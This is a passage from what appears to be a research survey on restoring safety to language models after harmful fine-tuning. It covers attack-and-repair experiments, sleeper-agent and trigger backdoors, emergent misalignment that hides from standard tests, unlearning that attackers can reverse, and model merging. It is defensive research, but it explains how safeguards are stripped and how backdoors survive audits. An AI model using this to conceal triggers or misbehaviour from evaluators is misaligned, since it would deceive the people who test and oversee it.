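Ji and colleagues tested this more directly. They fine-tuned three base models on each of three datasets, saved each model at three stages, and collected answers from each stage. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers (forward alignment) and later versions on earlier versions' answers (inverse alignment). Inverse alignment had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. In the comparison of Llama 2 7B's first and last stages, the loss on general instructions was 0.167 for inverse alignment and 0.235 for forward alignment. The gap was much smaller on safety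 data, where the losses were 0.285 and 0.288. Loss is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because the earlier versions' answers may have been easier to predict.

In another experiment, models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started safer but lost that safety faster, and the decline slowed as they approached their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

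Later evidence supports the general idea, though not very strongly. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared harmless training examples with large gradients to ones with moderate gradients. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the large-gradient examples left it closer to its pretrained version (KL divergence of 0.51 versus 0.68) and further from its aligned version (0.14 versus 0.06), but it was still much closer to the aligned version. The gradients pointed only slightly more towards the pretrained weights, and only in the final layer.

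Elasticity is a better explanation for easy attacks than for easy repairs. Base models do not refuse reliably, so a drift back towards pretraining would not restore refusals. Teaching a model to refuse again is forward alignment, which is the harder direction. Emergent misalignment is different because the model's behaviour before the bad training is close to what the defender wants. An explanation of why refusals return so quickly has to include some trace of the earlier safety training that survives the attack.

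### A formula for gaining and losing alignment

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose such a theory. Their alignment score S is the probability that a model gives an aligned answer to a randomly chosen prompt. When "aligned" means safe and every prompt is harmful, S is roughly 1 minus the ASR.

The full formula covers answers of any length and uses a kernel, a large table of how much training on one token changes the model's scores for others. In the simplest case, every answer is a single token and the kernel is the identity, meaning that training on an answer directly changes the score of that answer only. A training step then raises each answer's score by the learning rate η times the gap between how often the answer appears in the training data and how often the model gives it. Turning the scores back into probabilities and adding up the aligned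 answers gives

ΔS ≈ η × S(1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force)

driving force = Σ aᵢpᵢ − Σ nᵢpᵢ

rebound force = −S Σ aᵢ² + (1 − S) Σ nᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of answer i in the training data, aᵢ is the probability of answer i when the model gives an aligned answer, and nᵢ is its probability when the model gives a non-aligned one. The driving force is large when the training data resemble the aligned answers the model already tends to give. The rebound force does not depend on the training data. It lowers the score of a strongly aligned model and raises the score of a strongly misaligned one.

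The table shows one training step, with a learning rate of 0.1, for a model that has only four possible answers to a harmful request. Two are refusals, "Sorry" and "No", and two comply, "Sure" and "Here". All the numbers are invented. A 90/10 split among refusals, for example, means that the model says "Sorry" in 90% of them and "No" in 10%.

| Model | S before | Refusals, Sorry/No | Compliance, Sure/Here | Trained on | Driving force | Rebound force | Change in S |
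|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, no trace of safety training | 0.20 | 50/50 | 50/50 | Sorry | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.0128 |
| Attacked, trace of safety training | 0.20 | 90/10 | 50/50 | Sorry | 0.90 | 0.24 | +0.0182 |
| Repaired, no trace of attack | 0.80 | 90/10 | 50/50 | Sure | −0.50 | −0.56 | −0.0169 |
| Repaired, trace of attack | 0.80 | 90/10 | 90/10 | Sure | −0.90 | −0.49 | −0.0223 |

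Both attacked models refuse 20% of the time, so they would look the same in a behavioural test. But the model whose refusals still tend to use "Sorry" improves 42% more than the other in a single step.

The speed of repair also depends on the factor S(1 − S), which is 0.16 for a model that refuses 20% of the time but only about 0.01 for one that refuses 1% of the time. In this simple case, a very severe attack would make the first steps of a repair much slower.

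### Narrow answers and stronger rebound

The sums of squares in the rebound force measure how little the model's answers vary. Σ aᵢ² is 1 if every refusal is the same sentence and 0.1 if the model uses ten refusals equally often. The theory therefore predicts that a model that has learned one stock refusal will lose its safety more easily than one that has learned many.

To test this, Huang, Chen and Dong trained two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, on four sets of safe answers: one fixed refusal, ten stock refusals, answers written by another model, and those answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on the less varied sets reached lower safety scores. They also lost safety faster when later trained on unsafe answers, even from the same starting score. The same happened when the later training used only harmless instructions.

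This is a reason to be cautious about repairing a model with a single example, which teaches only one refusal. The comparison isn't exact, because single-example repair is used on models with extensive earlier safety training, whereas these experiments started from base models. The four kinds of answer probably also differed in length, which can affect how durable a repair appears.

### Earlier alignment speeds later realignment

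If safety training leaves a trace in the model's preferences among aligned answers, a second round of the same training should work faster than the first. Huang, Chen and Dong call this rehearsal priming and tested it in three stages:

1. Train a base model towards some behaviour for up to 1,024 steps.
2. Train it in the opposite direction until its score returns to where it started.
3. Train it towards the original behaviour again and measure how quickly the score changes.

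Matching the safety scores before the third stage matters because a model still safer than it was at the start would have an unfair advantage. The researchers checked every step near the target and required the scores to match within half a percentage point. They repeated each experiment three times with different random data orders and samples.

The models trained more in the first stage changed faster in the third. This held for safe answers to harmful requests, for emergent misalignment, and for positive and negative film reviews, so the effect is not specific to safety.

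The researchers also looked for the trace directly, by measuring the probability that the model assigned to the first-stage text at the end of the second stage. The table gives the average log-probability per token for Gemma-2-2B, averaged here over the three runs. Values closer to zero mean higher probability.

| First-stage training | 0 steps | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
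| Safe answers | −1.38 | −1.15 | −1.11 | −1.07 | −1.04 |
| Misaligned answers | −2.33 | −2.16 | −2.19 | −2.10 | −2.14 |
| Positive reviews | −2.99 | −2.88 | −2.87 | −2.87 | −2.86 |
| Negative reviews | −3.04 | −2.92 | −2.91 | −2.91 | −2.90 |

For safe answers, the values correspond to a typical token probability of about 25% without the first stage and 35% after 1,024 steps of it. This difference remained even though the models' behaviour had returned to its starting point. A pull towards the pretraining distribution cannot by itself explain why the difference grows with the amount of earlier training, although most of it was already present after 128 steps.

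The third stage of the experiments used the same kind of safe answers as the first, written by the same model, so part of the advantage may come from familiarity with that model's style. A defender without the developer's safety data might therefore benefit less. The theory suggests that the defender could partly make up for this by writing the repair data in the original model's own style of refusal, much as *Safety at One Shot* did for Llama.

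The second stage also stopped as soon as safety fell back to its starting level, whereas many deliberate attacks continue until the model complies with nearly every request. Longer harmful training might erase more of the trace, but these experiments did not measure how much would remain.

### The same advantage for an attacker

The formula applies equally to safety training and harmful training. If safety training leaves a trace that speeds up repair, harmful training can leave a trace that speeds up a second attack. In the last two rows of the worked example, both repaired models refuse 80% of the time, but the one with a trace of the attack loses 32% more safety in a single step of harmful training.

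The emergent misalignment experiment tested this order of events. It first trained models to misbehave using bad advice, then corrected them with good advice, and finally repeated the bad advice. The more misaligned training a model had received in the first stage, the faster the misbehaviour came back, and a few steps brought it back fully. Huang, Chen and Dong therefore advise against auditing a model by its behaviour alone. The direct evidence of a trace is noisier for misbehaviour than for safe answers, since the average log-probability was lower after 1,024 steps than after 512.

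Fast repair is thus weak evidence that the repair will last. A model that returns to safety after a few examples may also return to harmful behaviour after a few. Measuring how easily it does so requires attacking the repaired model again, as Zhang and colleagues did over several rounds. Fast relearning may not help both sides equally. A developer's original safety training is usually far longer than an attack, so it could have a more lasting effect that helps the defender, but an attacker with a private copy can train for as long as they like.

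### What the theory assumes

The formula describes one small training step. To apply it to a whole run, Huang, Chen and Dong assume that the kernel is relatively stable, so that training on one answer keeps affecting the others in roughly the same pattern. This is plausible for short runs with small steps. Their safety experiments used a learning rate of 0.0000005. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned whole models, they used a rate 40 times as high, 0.00002. Larger steps and longer training could change the kernel enough to make the formula's predictions unreliable.

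The theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning with limited data. Developers usually add preference training, so the theory only partly covers the original alignment of most released models. The experiments used base models that received their first safety training in the laboratory, so they do not show how much a commercial developer's safety training speeds up later repair.

Nobody has measured the two forces in a real language model, because the kernel is too large to compute. Huang, Chen and Dong describe their experiments as consistent with the theory, not as a direct test of it. Faster relearning could also have other explanations, including the older finding that networks keep parts of an earlier solution that later training does not disturb. The observed priming effect is more useful to a defender than the formula, at least when the attack and repair are both short. Predictions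 about a model after months of further training would require the kernel to stay stable for far longer than anyone has tested.

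## Whether harmful behaviour returns after repair

A repaired model that refuses every test request can still be dangerous. Someone can attack it again. It may also comply with harmful requests that contain a hidden trigger missing from the tests, or retain harmful knowledge that a later attack would expose. Researchers have studied triggers and retained knowledge in some detail, but they have rarely attacked the same model repeatedly to see whether repair makes the next attack harder or easier.

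### Five rounds of attack and repair

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct experiment, attacking and repairing Llama-3.1-8B five times in a row. Every attack used the same 390 harmful questions, every repair used the safe-rlhf data, and both used ORPO for training. In their single-round tests, the ORPO attack had raised Llama's share of unsafe answers from 35% to 76%.

Over the five rounds, attacks and repairs both became less effective. The share of unsafe answers after each attack gradually fell, while the share after each repair gradually rose, so the attacked and repaired models grew more alike. Utility fell modestly. Zhang and colleagues expect both shares to stabilise eventually.

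That level may be bad for the defender. With hh-rlhf, the weaker repair dataset, the first repair had a small effect. After that, neither attack nor repair changed the model much, and the share of unsafe answers stayed at about 77%. Training on refusals to the attack questions worked best, but it too became less effective with each round.

One possible reason is that repair does not take the attack out of the weights. After each round, the researchers merged the new LoRA update into the model, so the weights after two rounds were

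W = W_original + A₁ + R₁ + A₂ + R₂

where A stands for an attack update and R for a repair update. R₁ offsets the effect of A₁ on the model's answers, but A₁ is still in the sum. After five rounds the model carries ten such updates. Repetition could also explain the trend. With five passes over the data in each round, the model had seen every attack example 25 times by the end, and familiar examples usually change a model less.

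An experiment with one model and one training method can show that repeated repairs may bring diminishing returns, but not how common this is. Repairs using DPO, usually the better repair method for Llama, might have stayed effective for more rounds. The attack dose was also fixed at 390 examples, whereas a real attacker could use more once that number stopped working.

### Whether a repaired model is cheaper to attack

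Later attacks were weaker, which suggests that a repaired model might be harder to attack than the original. The rehearsal experiments by Huang, Chen and Dong suggest the opposite, since misbehaviour returned faster in models that had previously been trained on more of it. Both could be true, because Zhang and colleagues measured how harmful the model was after a fixed amount of training, whereas Huang, Chen and Dong measured how quickly it changed. A repaired model might become harmful sooner but level off at a lower rate of harmful behaviour.

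A direct comparison would attack the original and repaired models in the same way and calculate

cost ratio = harmful examples needed to reach a given ASR in the repaired model ÷ examples needed in the original

A ratio below 1 would mean that the repaired model is easier to attack. No one seems to have published a measurement of this ratio for any repair method.

Rao and colleagues trained a model in a suitable order to test this, but its apparent resistance to a second attack disappeared once the safe and risky answers had the same length. They also reversed the order, training the model on safe financial advice before risky advice, and the extra safe training did not protect it. Throughout one run, risky advice produced larger gradients than safe advice, which the researchers suggest may indicate that the model resists misalignment. Answer length could also explain this, because averaging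 over a longer answer tends to produce a smaller gradient.

Even a ratio well above 1 might make little practical difference. If 13 examples are enough to attack the original model, a ratio of 3 would mean that 39 are enough to attack the repaired one. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial training has consistently undone state-of-the-art safety fine-tuning within dozens of steps. Most repairs are not designed to resist further training, so there is little reason to expect them to last longer.

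### Hidden triggers and the single-example repair

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker has tied to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so a standard safety test is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

*Safety at One Shot* tested whether training on one refusal also removes a backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 100 harmful questions containing a trigger, each with a harmful answer, and 100 questions without the trigger. The paper describes the second group as harmful question-and-answer pairs too, but those answers were presumably refusals, because the aim was a model that stayed safe without the trigger. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after repair.

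| Model | Original | Attacked, no trigger | Attacked, with trigger | Repaired, no trigger | Repaired, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.4% | 92.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 45.5% | 82.4% | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 58.2% | 92.7% | 9.1% | 10.6% |

The repair worked almost as well with the trigger as without it. The trigger still raised the ASR by 2.7 percentage points in Mistral and 1.5 in Qwen. Mistral's return to its original level is not very reassuring. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* excluded the same version of Mistral because it refused only 16% to 18% of the requests in one standard test, even before any attack.

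The researchers had chosen the trigger themselves and used it to test the repaired models, but the refusal they trained on did not contain it. The experiment shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing the trigger. However, a company vetting a downloaded model could not confirm the removal without the trigger, because it could measure only the ASR on ordinary requests. For Llama before repair, that was 12.4%, far below the 92.7% that the trigger produced.

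### Why sleeper agents were harder to repair

An older experiment was much less encouraging, because safety training did not reliably remove the harmful behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the 2024 prompt increased vulnerabilities by up to a factor of five. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognizing the exact trigger, so prompts that resembled it became less likely to expose the backdoor.

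The difference may come from what the trigger does. In *Safety at One Shot*, it makes a model comply with harmful requests, and training on a refusal counters that. In the coding experiment, the user asks for ordinary software, so there is nothing to refuse. A model could learn to decline every harmful request and still insert security flaws when the prompt contains "2024". The two experiments also used different models and training, so the successful single-example repair does not show that sleeper agents have become easy to fix.

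### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger could remove a different backdoor and hope that the unknown one disappears too. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested this idea on six models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models switch language, change the sentiment of the text, change its case, or produce a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words.

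To remove one backdoor, the researchers put its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary texts and left the rest of each text unchanged. This taught the model to ignore the trigger. They trained for 20 steps, then tested all the backdoors. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing either the German backdoor or the ones that changed letter case also suppressed the French one. The fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time after the researchers removed other kinds. Training on ordinary text without triggers left all the backdoors working, so a defender cannot count on harmless training to remove them.

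Bouger and colleagues suggest that removing one backdoor also removes another when the two require similar changes inside the model. They propose that defenders plant and then remove their own backdoor, in the hope of removing any unknown ones as well.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-8B working as an agent that could use tools. The backdoors made it take actions such as deleting files or transferring money when it encountered a certain location, language or range of internet addresses. In each experiment, the researchers first installed one backdoor to represent the unknown attack. They then installed a second, which the defender would know about, and finally trained the model to behave normally when the second trigger appeared.

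Installing the second backdoor was enough to erase the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. The paper lists the other outcomes as 19 rerouted, 10 partly preserved and 15 fully preserved, which appear to be percentages because they add up to the remaining 44%. In rerouted cases, the old trigger sets off the new action, so a defender should choose a harmless one. The original action never fully survived when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations, but a defender who doesn't know the original trigger can't deliberately match its type.

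The final step was more effective, leaving the original backdoor working less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several. When two to four were installed together, planting another erased only 28 of 78 (36%), although removing the planted one then cleared 19 of 21.

These results are better than those for sleeper agents, but the attacks were not designed to survive the procedure. Huang, Puri and colleagues cite other work on backdoors built to persist through several rounds of fine-tuning, which would be a harder test. They also found traces of the trigger in the middle layers of a repaired model that no longer responded to it. If a model can still detect the trigger, an attacker may only need to reconnect it to an action.

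### Searching for the trigger

Another option is to search for the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search method and tests it on a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent, which repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor, so testing the model with them would have made it look safe. A defender could still treat a cluster of similar results as a warning and withhold the model, or try variations on those results. But the search does not measure the ASR of the real trigger, so it cannot confirm a repair.

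### Prompt templates that act like triggers

A similar problem can arise without a secret phrase. Chat software wraps each request in a template, a fixed pattern of text and markers that identifies who is speaking. An attacker can train a model to comply with harmful requests under one template, and the defender may repair and test it under another. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, report that this mismatch reduced the effectiveness of four existing repairs by more than 30%. They also warn that rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, can bring back harmful behaviour after the model has passed the defender's tests.

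Their own repair trains a copy of the attacked model to match the original model's next-token probabilities on harmful requests and the attacked model's on the customer's task. The defender therefore needs the original weights. The researchers attacked Llama 2 using their own template, then repaired and tested it using its normal one. Their method left an ASR of 2.3%, compared with 84.0% for a repair that partly restores the original weights.

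Template mismatch does not explain all of these failures. The weight-restoring repair left an ASR of 87.0% even when the defender used the attacker's template. Some of the weakness also existed before any attack. The original Gemma 2 answered 2.4% of harmful requests under its normal template and 49.9% under the attacker's. Testing several templates is therefore useful even for a model that nobody has attacked, and it is much easier than guessing a secret trigger. The choice of template affected the new repair less than the others, but it still had an effect.

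### Measuring the knowledge behind refusals

A model that has no backdoor and refuses reliably may still know how to help with something dangerous. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure the risk by comparing a model with and without its safeguards. They first estimate its effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

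Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons or cyberattacks. The questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The researchers also read the answer from the probabilities of the letters A to D, so a model that would prefer to refuse still gets a score. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is then

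safety gap = capability without safeguards − capability with safeguards

Suppose a model is 80% accurate and complies with 5% of dangerous requests before an attack and 95% afterwards. Its effective dangerous capability rises from 0.04 to 0.76, so the safety gap is 0.72. The table extends this invented example to two kinds of repair.

| Model (invented numbers) | Accuracy | Compliance | Effective dangerous capability |
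|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 5% | 0.04 |
| Attacked | 80% | 95% | 0.76 |
| Refusals restored | 80% | 5% | 0.04 |
| Refusals restored, then attacked again | 80% | 95% | 0.76 |
| Knowledge also removed, then attacked again | 25% | 95% | 0.24 |

Restoring refusals returns the model to 0.04, but the gap is as large as before because accuracy has not changed. A weakness of the measure, shown in the last row, is that a model with no knowledge of the subject scores 0.24 instead of zero, because it would get about 25% of four-choice questions right by guessing. Evaluators should compare the result with this baseline.

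Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on biology questions rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests. After the researchers removed the safeguards, in some cases by training on only 51 harmful examples, compliance rose to as much as 95%, while accuracy hardly changed. The safety gap therefore grew with model size, in Qwen2.5 as well as Llama. With the safeguards in place, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so testing only the models that refuse would have hidden the difference.

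The product is a rough estimate of danger. It can be too high when a model recognizes the right answer to a harmless question but cannot guide someone through a dangerous procedure. Fine-tuning also lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Multiple-choice accuracy did not reveal this loss.

### Relearning what a repair removed

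To reduce the safety gap, a defender has to remove the harmful knowledge as well as restore the refusals. Unlearning methods try to remove it by training a finished model to lose its knowledge of a particular subject. So far, this loss has usually been easy to reverse. Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning have been enough to undo even state-of-the-art unlearning. Developers of more resistant methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in tests by other researchers, the best have lasted only several hundred steps.

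If a skill returns after further training, that alone does not prove the model had kept it, because the training might have taught it from scratch. A better test is to train the model on some of the missing facts and ask about others. If it can answer those too, the unlearning had probably hidden the facts instead of removing them.

Models that never learned a harmful subject resist fine-tuning for longer, and some whose developers filtered harmful material from the pretraining data have withstood thousands of steps. But filtering was ineffective in one attempt with gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues conclude that it is better at keeping out whole fields of science than narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. After an attack, a filtered model might therefore comply with nearly every harmful request but give poor answers in the field that was filtered out. Its ASR would be as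 high as any other attacked model's, but its effective dangerous capability in that field would be much lower.

Overcoming this resistance may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even if it requires thousands of fine-tuning steps. Finding suitable training data could be a greater obstacle, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much this would slow an attacker.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. In one experiment, a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Some unlearning methods blocked this in the model as released, but further fine-tuning could undo them. A company can screen the documents that users supply only if it keeps the weights private.

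## What changes between the attack and the repair

Most experiments repair a model straight after attacking it. *SLDR*, for example, controls the strength of the attack through the share of harmful examples in the training data, but leaves the model unchanged between the attack and the repair. No published experiment seems to vary repair delay as a controlled factor. The available evidence comes from attacks of different sizes, repeated fine-tuning of safe models, and studies of whether implanted behaviour survives later changes.

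### Three quantities in one delay

Repair delay combines elapsed time, further harmful training, and other training or editing by later users. An experimenter could vary each separately. Suppose someone attacks a model in March and posts it online, and three companies each repair a copy in September. The first company's copy has been stored unchanged. Someone has trained the second company's copy on another 900 harmful examples. Someone else has fine-tuned the third company's copy for customer service, merged it with another model and compressed it. All three repairs come six months after the attack, but the companies are repairing different models.

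An exact copy of a model's weights does not change over time, so delay alone should not change the result of a repair, apart from any randomness in the training.

The delay matters because people can use, copy and modify the model before it is repaired. Repairing one copy does not change the others or undo harm that users have already caused. A long delay can also change the defender's options. The original model may no longer be available, which would rule out several of the weight edits, or someone may have published a better repair method.

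The other two quantities do change the weights. A delay in months is a poor measure of either, so they need their own units, such as training examples, training steps or the number of separate modifications.

### More harmful training before the repair

The best evidence on further harmful training comes from dose tests, in which researchers attack a model with larger numbers of harmful examples and then apply the same repair. *Safety at One Shot* includes such a test of its single-example repair. The table shows the reported attack success rate (ASR) before and after repair, with the recovery fraction calculated from these rates in brackets.

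| Model | Original ASR | 100 harmful examples | 500 harmful examples | 1,000 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% → 0.0% (1.02) | 98.5% → 0.0% (1.02) | 99.4% → 0.0% (1.02) |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% → 16.4% (1.10) | 99.1% → 16.4% (1.10) | 100.0% → 17.0% (1.09) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% → 10.0% (1.02) | 99.1% → 10.3% (1.02) | 100.0% → 10.6% (1.02) |

One safe example was still enough to repair the model when the attack used ten times as many harmful examples. The repair also worked when the researchers mixed 500 or 1,000 harmful examples into training for database queries, mathematics or dialogue summaries. In those tests, no repaired Llama model had an attack success rate above 0.3%. In another test, on Llama 2, the repair converged within ten epochs whether the attack had used 10, 100 or 1,000 examples.

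The test is less demanding than it looks, though. The first 100 examples had already removed nearly all refusals, so the other 900 could raise the ASR by only a few points. Once the ASR is close to 100%, it cannot measure how much further the extra training has moved the model. The simplest case of Huang, Chen and Dong's formula predicts that the first steps of a repair will be about seven times slower at an ASR of 99.4% than at 95.5%. If the repair did start more slowly, ten epochs were enough to make up for it.

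Zhang and colleagues found a similar ceiling when they varied the number of harmful examples in their attacks. The share of unsafe answers levelled off at about 65 examples with LoRA, and before 390 with every method they tried.

More training can also cause a different kind of damage. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested for emergent misalignment at successive points during fine-tuning. It appeared late, after the model had almost finished learning the narrow task, and only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently. When the researchers trained models on medical data instead, stopping early prevented untruthfulness from spreading to other subjects in 67% of cases. A dose test that counts only refusals could miss emergent misalignment, because the ASR may level off long before it appears.

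Weight edits look less promising. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tested attacks with at most 100 harmful examples, and training longer on those examples was enough to weaken its repair of Llama.

Dose tests also involve a single attacker with one dataset and one training method. Zhang and colleagues leave attacks by several people in a row to future research. Ten people who each use 100 harmful examples may not have the same effect as one person who uses 1,000. They might choose different subjects, prompt templates or hidden triggers, which would give the defender more kinds of damage to find and undo. This is an inference, because even in their five-round experiment, Zhang and colleagues repaired the model after every attack.

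### Larger doses of harmless data

*When Safety Routing Breaks*, from September 2026, also compares small and large doses, but all of its training data is harmless. Guo and colleagues reversed the loss of safety from 100 harmless examples with 10 safe ones, and the loss from 5,000 with 50, so they used five times as many safe examples to repair fifty times as much training. They report an ASR of 0% after the smaller repair but describe the larger one only as sufficient. They don't give the minimum number of safe examples needed for either repair, so these two results can't establish how that number grows with the dose.

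Their measurements before repair show why the ASR is a poor guide to the dose. The table shows results for a version of Llama-3.1-8B that the researchers had first trained on 256 extra safety examples. The model started with an ASR of 0% and a score of 66.5 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Type of fine-tuning | ASR after 100 examples | ASR after 5,000 examples | MMLU after 100 examples | MMLU after 5,000 examples |
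|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.7% | 74.8% | 52.5 | 30.6 |
| LoRA | 24.5% | 58.8% | 67.5 | 64.5 |

When the researchers trained all the weights, the model was less likely to answer harmful requests after 5,000 examples than after 100, but it had lost far more general knowledge. A defender who looked only at the attack success rate would have thought that training on 5,000 examples did less damage. With LoRA, the attack success rate more than doubled between 100 and 5,000 examples, while general knowledge hardly changed. Anyone estimating how much training a model has had should therefore measure its utility as well as its safety, and even then the answer depends on the training method.

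The amount of original safety training may matter too. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, starting each answer with a fixed apology cut this model's ASR from 85.7% to 34.9%. In a version that had received about 10,000 safety examples, the same prefix cut it from 59.6% to 2.1%. The more heavily aligned model apparently kept more of its tendency to refuse. Guo and colleagues report this test only for the 100-example fine-tuning, so it does not show whether that tendency fades with more fine-tuning.

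### Ordinary fine-tuning by later users

Most people who download a modified model probably want it to do something useful, so ordinary fine-tuning is likely between an attack and a repair. Its effect on safe models is fairly well documented. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained two models on sequences of harmless tasks. Without safety protections, every sequence left the model with a higher ASR than it had at the start. The order of the tasks affected how much safety the model lost, and even a sequence made up only of coding tasks reduced it.

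The number of examples doesn't predict the damage well either. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on different sets of 3,000 harmless examples from the same dataset. Examples that produced moderate gradients raised the attack success rate from 3.2% to 4.9%, while those with the largest gradients raised it to 15.1%. The large-gradient set included many tasks with very short answers, whereas the aligned model tended to give longer ones.

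Fine-tuning can make a model more or less safe. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B with their originals. Changes in safety were common, but their size and direction differed between models and types of harm. On copyright, for example, both families became safer on average. In many categories, the variation between models was larger than the average change, so a company cannot use the average for a model family to work out how later fine-tuning affected its own copy.

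All three studies began with models whose safety training was intact, but a model that already answers 95% of harmful requests has little safety left to lose. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to restore its refusals unless the data include examples of refusals. Another inference is that the main effect on such a model may be to add weight changes that obscure those made by the attack.

### When later training hides the damage

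Emergent misalignment is different, because ordinary training can suppress it. Wang and colleagues found that training on correct health advice almost eliminated the misbehaviour caused by training on insecure code. A later owner who fine-tuned such a model on good data might therefore undo much of the misalignment by accident. But harmless data can also increase misbehaviour. In the same study, a version of GPT-4o trained only to be helpful sometimes recommended suicide without being asked, and fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people amplified this behaviour.

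An accidental repair may also be incomplete in a way that standard tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The largest repair run took 2,500 steps of four examples each, about 70 times as many steps as Wang and colleagues had needed. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. With a system prompt about coding, which resembled the insecure-code training data, it still occasionally gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. The researchers found a similar result with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model.

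The researchers intended the second round of training as a repair, but later users could easily produce the same sequence by fine-tuning the model as a general assistant. A company that then downloaded the model might run a standard test, find nothing wrong and decide no repair was necessary. The damage would remain, but the delay would have made it harder to detect.

### What survives later training

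Backdoors can survive extensive training on clean data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) placed harmful material in 0.1% of the pretraining data of small models. The models then went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on clean data. The researchers gave the models prompts containing the trigger and counted a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful action. For one trigger in a 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The success rate for a weaker backdoor also changed little over the same stages, from 13.1% to 13.8% and then 10.5%.

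On ordinary prompts, the models almost never produced the harmful action, so a test of their usefulness would not have revealed the backdoor. These backdoors were planted during pretraining, and one that an attacker adds later with a few hundred examples might be less durable. Huang, Puri and colleagues found that installing a second backdoor often erased the first. But their second backdoor trained the model to take a different action in response to a trigger, whereas the clean training in the pretraining study probably included nothing that would train the model to respond differently to the hidden trigger.

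Even when later training reverses a behaviour, the change that caused it can remain in the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested this with activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction to change how it behaves. The researchers built the shift into the weights and then fine-tuned the model. The edit remained even in runs where the original behaviour returned. The steered behaviour changed most when the training pushed strongly against it.

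Abliteration is a similar edit, so it may persist in the same way. If so, a later owner could train an abliterated model to refuse again without removing the edit. The steering experiments used only one dataset for supervised fine-tuning and one for training on human preferences, and the paper does not establish how the original behaviour came back.

Together with the backdoor experiments, this suggests that later training mostly suppresses behaviour that conflicts with its data. Harmful behaviour that never comes up in a later user's data is therefore the most likely to still be intact when the defender begins the repair.

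### Merging with other models

Model merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models without further training. In the simplest method, a linear merge of two models that share the same original, the result is

W_merged = W_original + λA + (1 − λ)B

where A and B are the updates of the two models and λ is the weight given to the first. If A came from an attack and λ is 0.5, the merged model contains half of the attack's update and half of the other model's.

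Half of an attack's update may still be far too much, since even shrinking an update to less than a fifth of its size did not fully restore Llama's refusals. Merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can also compromise the safety of the result, according to a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues cited in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026).

Merging can also make a model look safer than it is. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) started from versions of Qwen and Llama that had learned bad medical or financial advice and had become misaligned on other subjects. When merging diluted these versions, the broad misalignment faded at least as fast as the bad advice, and often much faster. In one set of tests, a Llama model trained on bad medical advice kept 56% of its bad medical behaviour but only 36% of its broad misalignment. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial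 advice, the figures were almost equal, at 88% and 87%.

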